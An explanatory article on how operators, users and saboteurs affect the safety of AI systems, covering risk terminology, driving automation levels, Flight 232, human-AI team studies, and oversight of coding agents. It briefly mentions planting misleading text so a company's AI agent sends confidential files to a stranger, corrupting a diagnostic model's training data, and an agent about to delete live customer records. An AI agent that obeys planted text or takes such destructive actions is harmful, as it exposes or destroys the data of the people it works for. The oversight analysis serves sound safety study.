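# How people raise or lower the safety of AI systems: skilled operation, misuse and sabotage

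## The ways people affect the safety of an AI system

An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Such systems now steer cars, read medical scans and do office work. People can make them safer, as when a driver brakes because the car has misread the road. People can also make them less safe by pressing the wrong button, using a system where its maker never meant it to run, or damaging it on purpose. The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the German standards bodies DIN and DKE, includes among its six central recommendations that humans be treated as part of the system in every phase of its life.

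### Hazard, harm and risk

Most of the basic terms come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards organisations wrote for people who draft safety standards. A car with partial driving automation can illustrate all the terms. It steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises constantly. Suppose the car is approaching motorway roadworks, where old lane markings still lead straight into a concrete barrier.

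Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. In this example, the harm would be hurt passengers and a wrecked car. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy vehicle at speed whose steering can follow the wrong line. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, as the passengers are when they near the roadworks. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as the car starting to veer towards the barrier. A driver with hands on the wheel may still prevent anyone from being hurt.

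Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. According to ISO/IEC, the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Drivers affect the last of these. The following example uses invented numbers and simply multiplies the elements together. If cars of this model pass such roadworks 100,000 times a year with the feature on, and the car follows the old marking on one pass in 1,000, there are 100 hazardous events a year. If drivers correct the steering in 95 of them, there are five crashes. If drivers have grown inattentive and correct only 80, there are 20 crashes, so the risk has quadrupled even though the carmaker has not changed the software.

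The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, uses the same two components, probability and severity, in its definitions, which are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a European standard that was still a draft in May 2026, also uses them. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. This addition is important for software because a program that leaks a patient's file may not cause any injury or physical damage.

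Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. The ISO/IEC guide ranks safer design first, then guards and protective devices, and information for the user last, because people may not follow it. The carmaker in the example could redesign the feature so that it recognises most roadworks and does not steer through them. If that cuts the hazardous events from 100 to 20, and drivers still correct 95% of them, one crash a year remains. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a society tolerates at the time. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and warns that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard.

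The guide's examples of protective measures also include training and supervision. An assessor therefore has to consider the operator both as a safeguard and as a possible source of problems.

### The people around the system

An operator here means a person who runs, supervises or can intervene in an AI-enabled system while it works. Operators do not have to be on site. Neurohr (2025) describes automated ships whose operators monitor them, and in some situations steer them, from control centres ashore.

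Legal texts give "operator" other meanings. In the AI Act, it means providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, most of whom never operate the system directly. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), the machinery law that a 2023 regulation replaces, uses the word for anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine.

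An end user is the person who uses the system for its result. The driver of a private car is both operator and end user, but in a warehouse the roles may be split, with one employee supervising the robots and another only collecting what they bring. A bystander does not take part in using the system but can be harmed, or cause harm, by being near it, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The University of York's *Human/machine interactions*, an entry in the university's guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, tells engineers to look for deviations that arise from "another human in the environment" as well as from the operator. The entry's section on practical guidance contains only the words "To be determined".

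Maintainers repair, adjust and update the system, and they can introduce a fault long before anyone uses it. Bruce Nagy, a US Navy research engineer, and Scot Miller of the Naval Postgraduate School give an example in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021). A ship's maintenance team has to load new training data into a weapon over a poor connection. The download breaks off several times, the checks that should reveal a bad copy go wrong, and the crew believe they have a good one. The weapon may now malfunction, and nobody on board can estimate how likely that is.

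Developers build and train the system. Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, so a company that outsources all the engineering can still be the provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies how much control the provider must have over the outside developer as one of the points that need careful analysis. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so a taxi company with a fleet of partly automated cars can be a deployer, but a private motorist who drives the same model for personal errands is not.

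Deployers affect safety mostly indirectly, through the staff they choose, the hours they set and the training they pay for. When the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, lawmakers kept a duty on providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of staff who operate their systems, but added that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. They did not change the definitions of provider, deployer and intended purpose. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to the classes of product in Section B of Annex I, but the terms "provider" and "deployer" are still useful for describing people's roles where the associated duties do not apply.

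### Levels of driving automation

How much a driver can help or hurt safety depends on how much of the driving the car does. The standard scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association. The scale concerns the "dynamic driving task". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' explainer, describes this task as steering, braking and accelerating, watching the vehicle and the road, and deciding when to change lanes, turn or signal. The examples in the summary below come from PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign.

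| Level | What the person in the driver's seat must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Drive; features only warn or help for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Drive and supervise constantly; the car steers or controls speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial driving automation | Drive and supervise constantly; the car steers and controls speed | Both at once |
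| 3, conditional driving automation | Take over when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4, high driving automation | Nothing, within limited conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5, full driving automation | Nothing, in all conditions | As Level 4, but everywhere |

The automation level describes the feature in use, not the car. The same car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in the next village. A driver who loses track of the change may try to supervise a system that is off, or steer against one that is still on.

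SAE International also defines each level by the role the design expects the person to perform, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The level therefore indicates who should be watching the road, but doesn't measure how often that person does.

At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must remain ready to take over. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) describes a case where that person doesn't respond and the car falls back on a simple strategy, such as stopping in its lane. The roadworks example uses a Level 2 car because at that level the driver is the main protection against a steering mistake.

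### Intended purpose

Judging whether someone has used a system properly requires knowing its intended purpose, which the AI Act leaves to the provider to define. This is the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider describes them in the instructions for use, promotional or sales material and statements, and technical documentation. For the car in the example, the intended purpose might be steering and speed control on divided motorways with visible lane markings, under the driver's constant supervision.

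Those documents have different readers. The technical documentation exists largely so that authorities can check compliance, and the drafters at CEN-CENELEC note that it is not part of the material users receive with the system. A driver could exceed a limit without knowing it if the limit appears only there. The documents can also conflict. If the manual requires hands on the wheel and the advertisement shows a driver with folded arms, both are evidence of the intended purpose, and the Act's definition does not rank them.

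ISO/IEC use the related term "intended use". When a product comes with no information, generally understood patterns of usage determine this. That approach works for a hammer but less well for a software agent, which Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, defines as an autonomous software system that uses AI to carry out tasks, make decisions and interact with its environment. Few settled patterns of usage exist for agents, and a provider may describe an agent so broadly that almost any use is covered. In that case, the deployer's own rules about what the agent may access or change often set clearer limits than the provider's description.

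### Sorting what people do

Most of the conduct that matters for safety can be sorted by whether the use is within the system's intended purpose and whether the person means to cause harm. Harm has to include damaging or stopping the system itself, since someone who wants to shut down a hospital's software may not intend to hurt any patients.

| | The person means no harm | The person means harm |
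|---|---|---|
| **Within the intended purpose** | Skilled handling or use error | Sabotage |
| **Outside the intended purpose** | Misuse | Sabotage |

Skilled handling and use error share a cell because both come from people trying to use the system properly, but they differ in their effects. In skilled handling, the operator prevents or limits harm that the system would otherwise have caused. The driver at the roadworks sees where the old markings lead and steers back into the lane. A radiologist spots a shadow the software missed and orders a second scan. An employee supervising a software agent notices that it is about to delete the live customer records instead of the test copy, and stops it.

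A use error is an action or omission that leads to a result the person neither intended nor expected. A driver pulls a lever once instead of twice and believes the car is steering itself when only the cruise control is on. A nurse types a patient's weight in pounds into a field that expects kilograms, and the dosing software recommends more than twice the right amount. An office worker approves an agent's plan after reading its first line, and the agent emails a price list to the wrong customers.

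Misuse means using a system outside its purpose, often knowingly, but without aiming to cause harm. A driver turns on the motorway feature on a winding country road because the drive home is dull. A clinic with a long waiting list runs children's scans through a tool designed for adults. A manager gives an agent built to draft letters the password to the payment system to save an afternoon. All three may know they are taking a risk, but that does not make their actions sabotage, because sabotage requires an intent to cause harm.

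Sabotage is a deliberate human act meant to make a system fail, do harm or stop working. For example, a dismissed mechanic might damage a car's camera, causing the car to lose its lane. A hospital employee might corrupt the records used to train a diagnostic model, which then begins to miss tumours. An outsider might plant misleading text where a company's AI agent will read it, and the agent might then send confidential files to a stranger. The hospital employee may have used only ordinary access and functions, so the table lists sabotage in both rows. The term does not cover harmful conduct that originates in an AI system itself.

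Investigators will often find it hard to tell an accident from sabotage. A car that drifts towards a barrier leaves much the same trace whether mud or an attacker covered its camera, and logs seldom contain evidence of intent.

Nagy and Miller reproduce a similar scheme that divides the failures of AI-enabled weapons into faulty system outputs, problems in how people and machines work together, and attacks by an adversary. They also list 31 root causes, which make at least 465 combinations to check across at least 15 weapon functions. They don't give misuse its own category, but include operators who misuse the system "accidentally or intentionally" under operator-induced error, along with those who are overwhelmed or confused.

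The list covers failures, so it also leaves out skilled handling, but skill still matters indirectly. Under the Navy's rules, a software function counts as less critical if a person takes part in it, and it may then not need a detailed check of its code. Nagy and Miller look for places to add such a person, with controls to take over or abort. The lower rating is based on the person's ability to intervene, not on how often they would do so in time, which the roadworks figures suggest can make a large difference.

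### Why the kinds need different evidence

Researchers can study skill and error by measuring performance under set conditions, because the people being tested aren't trying to defeat the measurement. They can put fifty drivers in a simulator, let the car drift towards the barrier at the same point on every run, and count how many correct it in time. The count will change with fatigue, the warning sound and the length of the drive, which the researchers can also vary.

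Assessing misuse requires evidence about what people do when nobody is directing them. If a driving feature designed for motorways works passably on country roads, some drivers will use it there, and the carmaker can learn roughly how many from driving records, complaints and interviews. Convenience and habit drive this behaviour, so it tends to recur across many users and is predictable even though each driver is free to do otherwise. But drivers adapt, relaxing as the feature proves reliable, and some will look for ways to silence an annoying alarm. Measurements of misuse can therefore become outdated and must be repeated after every change to the design.

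Saboteurs adapt to the safeguards they see. Suppose that honest mistakes reach a company's software agent by two routes, ten a year by each. A check that closes one route leaves about ten mistakes a year. If an attacker instead makes twenty attempts a year, half by each route, the attacker can respond to the check by moving all twenty to the open route, and the company may have gained almost nothing. Last year's count of attacks by route is therefore a poor guide to next year's. A company learns more by asking which routes are open, to whom, and how much damage a person could do by each.

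## Skilled handling: how operators prevent harm

An assessor can credit an operator with skilled handling only after establishing that harm was coming and that the operator's action stopped or reduced it. The driver who steers away from the old markings at the roadworks meets both conditions. So does a driver who brakes late and hits the barrier at 30 km/h instead of 100, because braking made the harm much smaller.

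### Obedience, luck and oversight on paper

Suppose a driver changes lanes for the next exit just before the car would have veered towards the barrier. Nobody gets hurt, but the driver noticed nothing and was lucky. One way to tell luck from skill is to ask whether the driver would have done the same if the lane markings had been correct. This driver would have, whereas a skilled driver would have left the steering alone. Luck and skill are often mixed in real incidents, so separating them takes many similar cases, over which a skilled driver should keep doing better than chance.

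Skilled operators follow procedures most of the time, but they also recognise when a procedure doesn't fit the case in front of them. Someone who does whatever the screen or the manual says adds no protection beyond what its author already put there. If a nurse gives every dose that the dosing software recommends, patients are only as safe as the software is accurate. When the software recommends a dose that would suit a healthy adult, a nurse who knows that the patient's kidneys are failing can protect the patient by ringing the pharmacist.

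Organisations sometimes name a person as overseer without giving them any means of changing the outcome. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), a record of a US workshop on AI risk management, Missy Cummings of George Mason University described people who could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. She used the example to argue that "human in the loop" needs a better definition. A hospital creates the same problem if it requires a doctor to sign off every scan that software has read but allows only ten seconds for each.

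### From noticing to acting

To prevent harm, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose an action and carry it out in time. A delay in any of these steps leaves less time for the others. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so if it starts to veer 84 metres before a barrier, the driver has three seconds to respond. Suppose an attentive driver takes one second to notice the drift, then half a second each to see that the car is following an old lane line, decide to steer and turn the wheel. The driver needs two and a half seconds in total and avoids the barrier. A driver who spends the first second looking at a phone needs three and a half seconds and hits the barrier, even if every other step is just as fast.

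To notice a problem, an operator needs information and a sense of what normal looks like. A driver can see the road, but someone supervising a software agent sees only what the screen displays, and can't tell from a line such as "removed outdated records" that the records belong to current customers. Operators learn what normal looks like through practice. A radiologist who has read thousands of healthy scans may notice a shadow that a newcomer would miss.

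Diagnosis takes knowledge of the system and, often, time to test an idea, but it doesn't have to be complete. The driver at the roadworks can steer back without knowing why the software followed the old markings. A confident wrong diagnosis can do more damage than an incomplete one, for example if the driver decides the car is following a legitimate diversion and lets it continue.

To act, an operator needs options and the authority to use them. An employee who suspects that an agent is about to delete live data must be free to stop it without first finding a manager, and without expecting trouble if the alarm is false. Formal permission may not be enough. At the National Academies workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people from speaking up about safety.

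To act, an operator needs a control that works and enough practice to use it under pressure. A driver who has never overridden the automated steering may not know how hard to pull the wheel. Practice is hard to get when a failure is rare, and some failures have no written procedure to practise.

### United Airlines Flight 232

The crew of United Airlines Flight 232 faced a failure of that kind on 19 July 1989. Their three-engined DC-10 had no AI, but the autopilot was flying it when the emergency began, so the pilots had to go from supervising to controlling within moments. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes the sequence of events.

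At 3.16 in the afternoon, at 37,000 feet, the crew heard a loud bang and felt the airframe shudder. The instruments showed that the tail engine had failed, and the captain, Al Haynes, called for the engine shutdown checklist. While working through it, the flight engineer noticed that the gauges for hydraulic pressure and fluid read zero. A DC-10's pilots need hydraulic pressure to move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The first officer reported that he couldn't control the plane, which was already descending in a right turn.

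Haynes took over, confirmed that the controls did nothing, and reduced the thrust of the left engine. With the right engine now pushing harder, the aircraft rolled back towards level. He did this long before the crew knew the extent of the damage. They also deployed a generator driven by the airflow, which should have powered a backup pump, but it did not restore any pressure. At about 3.42, the flight engineer went into the cabin to look at the tail and found that both horizontal stabilisers were damaged.

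The crew and the people helping them struggled to diagnose the failure. In *The Crash of United Flight 232*, a talk at a NASA research centre, Haynes (1991) recalled that the flight engineer took a long time to convince the airline's maintenance experts that all three hydraulic systems had failed. The systems were independent, and Haynes said the odds of losing all three were a billion to one. He also admitted that the crew wrongly believed they had the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, more or less under control, and reported this to air traffic control.

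Once the crew understood that the hydraulics were gone, they had no checklist to follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told* quoted an investigator saying that no written procedure existed for losing all three systems, and an airline executive saying that the crew had not trained for it because it was considered "extremely unlikely". Fitch, an off-duty instructor sitting in first class, offered to help. Haynes gave him the two remaining throttles, which left both pilots free to work the control wheels. The aircraft kept pulling to the right, so Fitch had to set each throttle separately, with one in each hand.

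Air traffic control had planned for the aircraft to land on an 8,999-foot runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft lined up with a closed 6,600-foot runway instead, and Haynes decided to continue because left turns were so difficult. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose pitched down and the right wing dropped. The aircraft touched down at 4 p.m., 44 minutes after the engine failed, then rolled over, broke up and burned. The crash killed 111 of the 296 people on board, and another passenger died of his injuries a month later.

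The recovery saved 184 people, but airlines could not count on repeating it. Investigators later asked other DC-10 pilots to attempt the landing in a simulator with the same failure. They could keep the aircraft in the air but could not reliably land it on a runway. Haynes put luck first among his five reasons for the number of survivors. The weather was calm and clear, and it was daylight, which mattered because the closed runway had no working lights. Two local hospitals were changing shifts, so they had double their usual staff, and 285 members of the National Guard were on duty at the airport.

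According to Code7700, a website by a professional pilot, crews of the larger Boeing 747 who trained for the same emergency concluded that they could bring the aircraft down somewhere large and flat but that reaching a runway was "next to impossible", even though four engines gave them more control than Haynes had. Their training followed the loss of a Japan Airlines 747 in 1985, whose crew kept it flying for about half an hour without hydraulics before it hit a mountain and 520 people died. The remedy on the 747 was to add plugs that stop the hydraulic systems from draining when a line breaks. This is a safer design, the kind of remedy that the ISO/IEC guide ranks first.

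The emergency that the Flight 232 crew faced also resulted from other people's failure. Inspectors at the airline's engine workshop had missed a fatigue crack in a fan disk, and the NTSB traced the probable cause to inspection procedures that took too little account of human limitations.

### Do people mainly create safety?

Accident reports tend to dwell on failures, such as a missed crack. In *The Human Contribution* (2008), James Reason, a British psychologist known for his work on human error, describes people both as a hazard and as heroes who recover a situation when other defences have failed.

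Erik Hollnagel helped found resilience engineering, the study of how organisations adjust before, during and after a disturbance. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he called the traditional approach Safety-I, which defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong and improves it by finding and removing the causes of accidents. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. On this view, procedures never quite match actual conditions, and work succeeds because staff keep adjusting to the difference. These adjustments occasionally lead to an accident, so an investigator who studies only accidents will see adjusting as a fault to eliminate.

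People who introduce an AI system can accidentally stop operators from correcting its errors. For example, a hospital's scheduling software might double-book the operating theatre on public holidays, and a clerk who knows this might correct the list by hand. If the hospital then locks the schedule to prevent human error, it also prevents the clerk's corrections, which it may not know about.

The trouble with Safety-II is measuring how much people contribute to safety. Rescues attract attention, but many failures to rescue go unnoticed. Suppose dosing software recommends 1,000 wrong doses a year and pharmacists stop 200 of them. Of the 800 patients who get the wrong dose, most recover without anyone suspecting an error, and only ten injuries come to light. The hospital records 200 rescues and ten failures, so pharmacists appear to catch 95% of the wrong doses when they actually catch 20%.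 Incentives can distort the records further. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned at the National Academies workshop that rewarding staff for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any.

Hollnagel could rightly reply that the records also miss many small corrections, such as the clerk's, that nobody writes down. Incident records can therefore mislead in either direction. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has separately objected that Safety-I poorly describes the work of engineers in hazardous industries, who have long designed against hazards before any accident happens.

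Safety-II is useful for directing researchers to ordinary work, but it doesn't establish that people create most of the safety in a given system. To establish that, researchers need to know how many chances there were to prevent harm, which usually means running a trial or planting errors themselves.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that studies with different scoring can be compared.

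Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. On average, using only the stronger one would therefore have given better measured performance.

The average hides a large split. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system with the same accuracy for different tasks:

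| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling software that can. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence, made no significant difference.

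These results are limited evidence about safety. They measure average performance on tasks chosen by researchers, mostly choices from a fixed set of answers, but an operator's value may come from handling one rare case that barely affects the average. They also exclude tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone. AI systems have improved a lot since 2023, so the AI is probably the stronger of the two in more cases now. An employer can't assume that a person who improved results with an older model will still do so with its successor.

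Vaccaro and colleagues thought that giving people and AI different parts of a task might work better than having both make the whole decision, but only three of the experiments had tried this. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, has since tested a related arrangement in clinics. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram, and Lund University says these specialists are in short supply. In the trial, AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

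*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of a trial in which 105,934 women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

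This difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Press coverage emphasized it anyway. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), for instance, described it as a 12% reduction. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

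The evidence on detection is stronger. Gommers and colleagues found that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and that both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

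So removing a second reader from many examinations did not make screening less safe, and the whole arrangement found more cancers. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it is impossible to say how much of the result came from radiologists correcting the software. The trial does suggest that a hospital can get more from its specialists by focusing them on the riskier scans than by having two of them read every scan.

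### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies also ration human attention. Their cars have no driver, and remote staff step in mainly when a car sends a request for help. At the US company Waymo, a remote worker can answer a question or suggest a path, for instance around a blocked lane, while the car keeps steering and braking itself.

Remote assistance works best when the car has stopped or slowed down and can wait. The remote worker can see that a police officer is waving traffic through, or that a closed lane has reopened, and may interpret the scene better than the software does. But if the software makes a mistake without detecting it, the car sends no request for help. If a pedestrian stepped out two seconds ahead of the car, even a worker already watching the video would have too little time to recognise the danger and respond over a mobile network. Remote assistance is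 a poor substitute for the driver at the roadworks, who is there to catch mistakes that the car has not detected.

Requests can also arrive faster than staff can answer them. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The staff had the authority and presumably the knowledge to help, but too little time. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few workers when many cars need help at once for the same reason.

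The overall safety benefit of remote staff is hard to estimate. A company can count the requests they answer, but many of those would have caused only a delay if left unanswered, and the count omits cases where a car should have requested help but didn't.

### Supervising software agents

Users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the agent, reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

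Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The news site The Decoder played down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase could also be because users who approve each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Most interruptions don't appear to prevent harm. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user wanted to take the next step themselves.

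Knowing the subject seems to help when things go wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and compared users doing similar work. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, experts still achieved success confirmed by the records 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Expertise here meant command of the task, so an accountant who knew which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without being a programmer.

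The ratings of expertise and success behind that gap are not independent. An AI model made both from the same transcripts, and it counted correcting the agent as a sign of expertise. Success also isn't the same as safety. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, against 5 to 7% for everyone else, and giving up is sometimes the safest thing an inexperienced person can do.

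Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with the agent. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester allowed it. No dangerous command ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. A person who clicks through prompts like this provides little oversight in practice. The decline with repetition is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough.

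The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the experiment avoids the problem with the pharmacists' records, because the researchers knew exactly how many dangerous commands each person had seen.

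According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of an AI agent's permission prompts in ordinary use but reject 39% of its plans for a whole piece of work. The high approval rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Some of the rejected plans will also have been turned down more for taste than for danger. Even so, people seem to think harder about one decision whose consequences they can follow than about the fiftieth request to run a command.

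### When an operator adds safety

A company may want an employee to supervise an agent with access to its customer records. The employee can make the work safer if they have relevant information that the agent lacks, such as which database is live, and if the screen shows which one the agent is about to change. A reviewer without such information is like the people judging hotel reviews, and may overrule the agent when it is right.

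The company also has to make the agent wait. An employee who is watching can't stop a deletion that takes effect in a second, but they can if a rule holds every deletion until someone approves it. They need the authority to refuse without first explaining themselves to a manager. There also have to be few enough requests for them to read each one, even on the busiest day, which probably means letting the agent carry out harmless actions without asking.

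Finally, the company should test the arrangement by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting how often the employee stops it. These tests also give the employee practice with an event that may otherwise come up once in several years. If the employee misses most of them, the company can send fewer requests for review or show more of the information behind each one. Until the results improve, it needs to protect the records in a way that does not depend on the employee, such as with backups that the agent cannot reach.

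## Use error: how willing operators lower safety

An employee who approves an agent's dangerous request is usually trying to do the job well and doesn't expect harm, so the approval is a use error. Failing to act can also be a use error, as when a driver doesn't brake.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists commonly divide errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, a scheme that owes much to James Reason. In a slip, the plan is sound but the action goes wrong, as when a nurse means to enter a weight of 70 kg and types 700. In a lapse, memory fails, as when a driver switches off the automated steering to pass a parked van, forgets to switch it back on, and expects the car to steer itself round the next bend. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan correctly but the plan is wrong. For example, a radiologist who believes that the software checks for rib fractures as well as tumours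 may not look for fractures.

Dosing software can reject 700 kg as impossible, and a car can sound a chime when its steering feature is off. Prompts like these would not help the radiologist, who has no reason to think anything is missing. The hospital has to correct this misunderstanding, for instance by listing on every report what the software did not examine.

Investigators can easily confuse a mistake with misuse. Suppose two drivers crash on the same country road while using a feature meant only for motorways. One knew about this limit and ignored it, which is misuse. The other had seen a brochure showing the feature on a similar road and thought it was allowed, which is a use error. The cars' records could be identical, so investigators need evidence of what each driver knew to tell the cases apart. A driver who never opened the manual but was trying to drive properly also made a use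 error, though adding a page to the manual won't prevent similar crashes.

### Another meaning of "misuse"

Much of the research on these errors uses "misuse" in a different sense. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America and a researcher at Honeywell, set out four terms for how people deal with automation:

| Their term | Meaning | Closest category by purpose and intent |
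|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing to switch automation on or off | Ordinary operation |
| Misuse | Relying on it too much, so that monitoring fails or decisions become biased | Mostly use error |
| Disuse | Relying on it too little | Use error, if harm follows |
| Abuse | Automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance | A failing of the provider or deployer |

Parasuraman and Riley define "misuse" as relying on automation too much, so a radiologist who trusts the software too much is misusing it, even when reading exactly the scans it was built for. They call it "abuse" when designers and managers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever remains, and they warned that this can lead operators to rely on the system too much or too little. Neither term implies a wish to do harm. A hospital would be abusing automation in this sense if it bought scan-reading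 software, halved the time allowed for each scan and left its radiologists to cope.

Disuse is easy to overlook because the system worked correctly. A nurse who has heard 50 false alarms from a monitor in a week may silence the next one, even though it is real. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that operators often rely on automation too much as well as too little. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) linked both errors to the operator's trust. Making people more suspicious of the system therefore won't solve the problem by itself, since some of them will then ignore it when it is right.

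### Why people stop watching

The classic account of these problems is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It begins with the designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates the tasks that are easy to automate and leaves the operator with the rest, plus the job of checking that the automation works, which people do badly.

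After an operator has checked a display hundreds of times and found everything normal, checking seems to achieve nothing, and the operator turns to more interesting things. When a failure comes, the operator is probably looking elsewhere. Bainbridge, citing laboratory experiments on vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. She added that making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

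Attention also declines over months as the operator learns that the system seldom fails, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB reviewed the evidence for it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. It concluded that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. David Bates of Harvard University expressed the same worry about medical AI at the National Academies workshop.

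An improvement to a system can therefore be partly or wholly lost if users catch a smaller share of the remaining failures. Suppose software fails in 1,000 of every million cases and its users catch 90% of the failures, so 100 get through. The provider then cuts the failures to 200, but users now see them so rarely that they catch only 40%, and 120 get through. The upgrade has increased the harm, and it would have helped only if users had kept catching more than half of the failures.

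### Automation bias

Automation bias can also make people miss a failure even when they are looking at it. Some make errors of omission, such as passing over a tumour because the software did not mark it, while others act on a wrong recommendation, such as ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

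| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a clinic would presumably accept, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the percentages may not carry over to hospitals. The direction of the effect is more likely to, since radiologists who could grade about four mammograms in five correctly with good advice did far worse with bad advice, although the images contained the evidence they needed.

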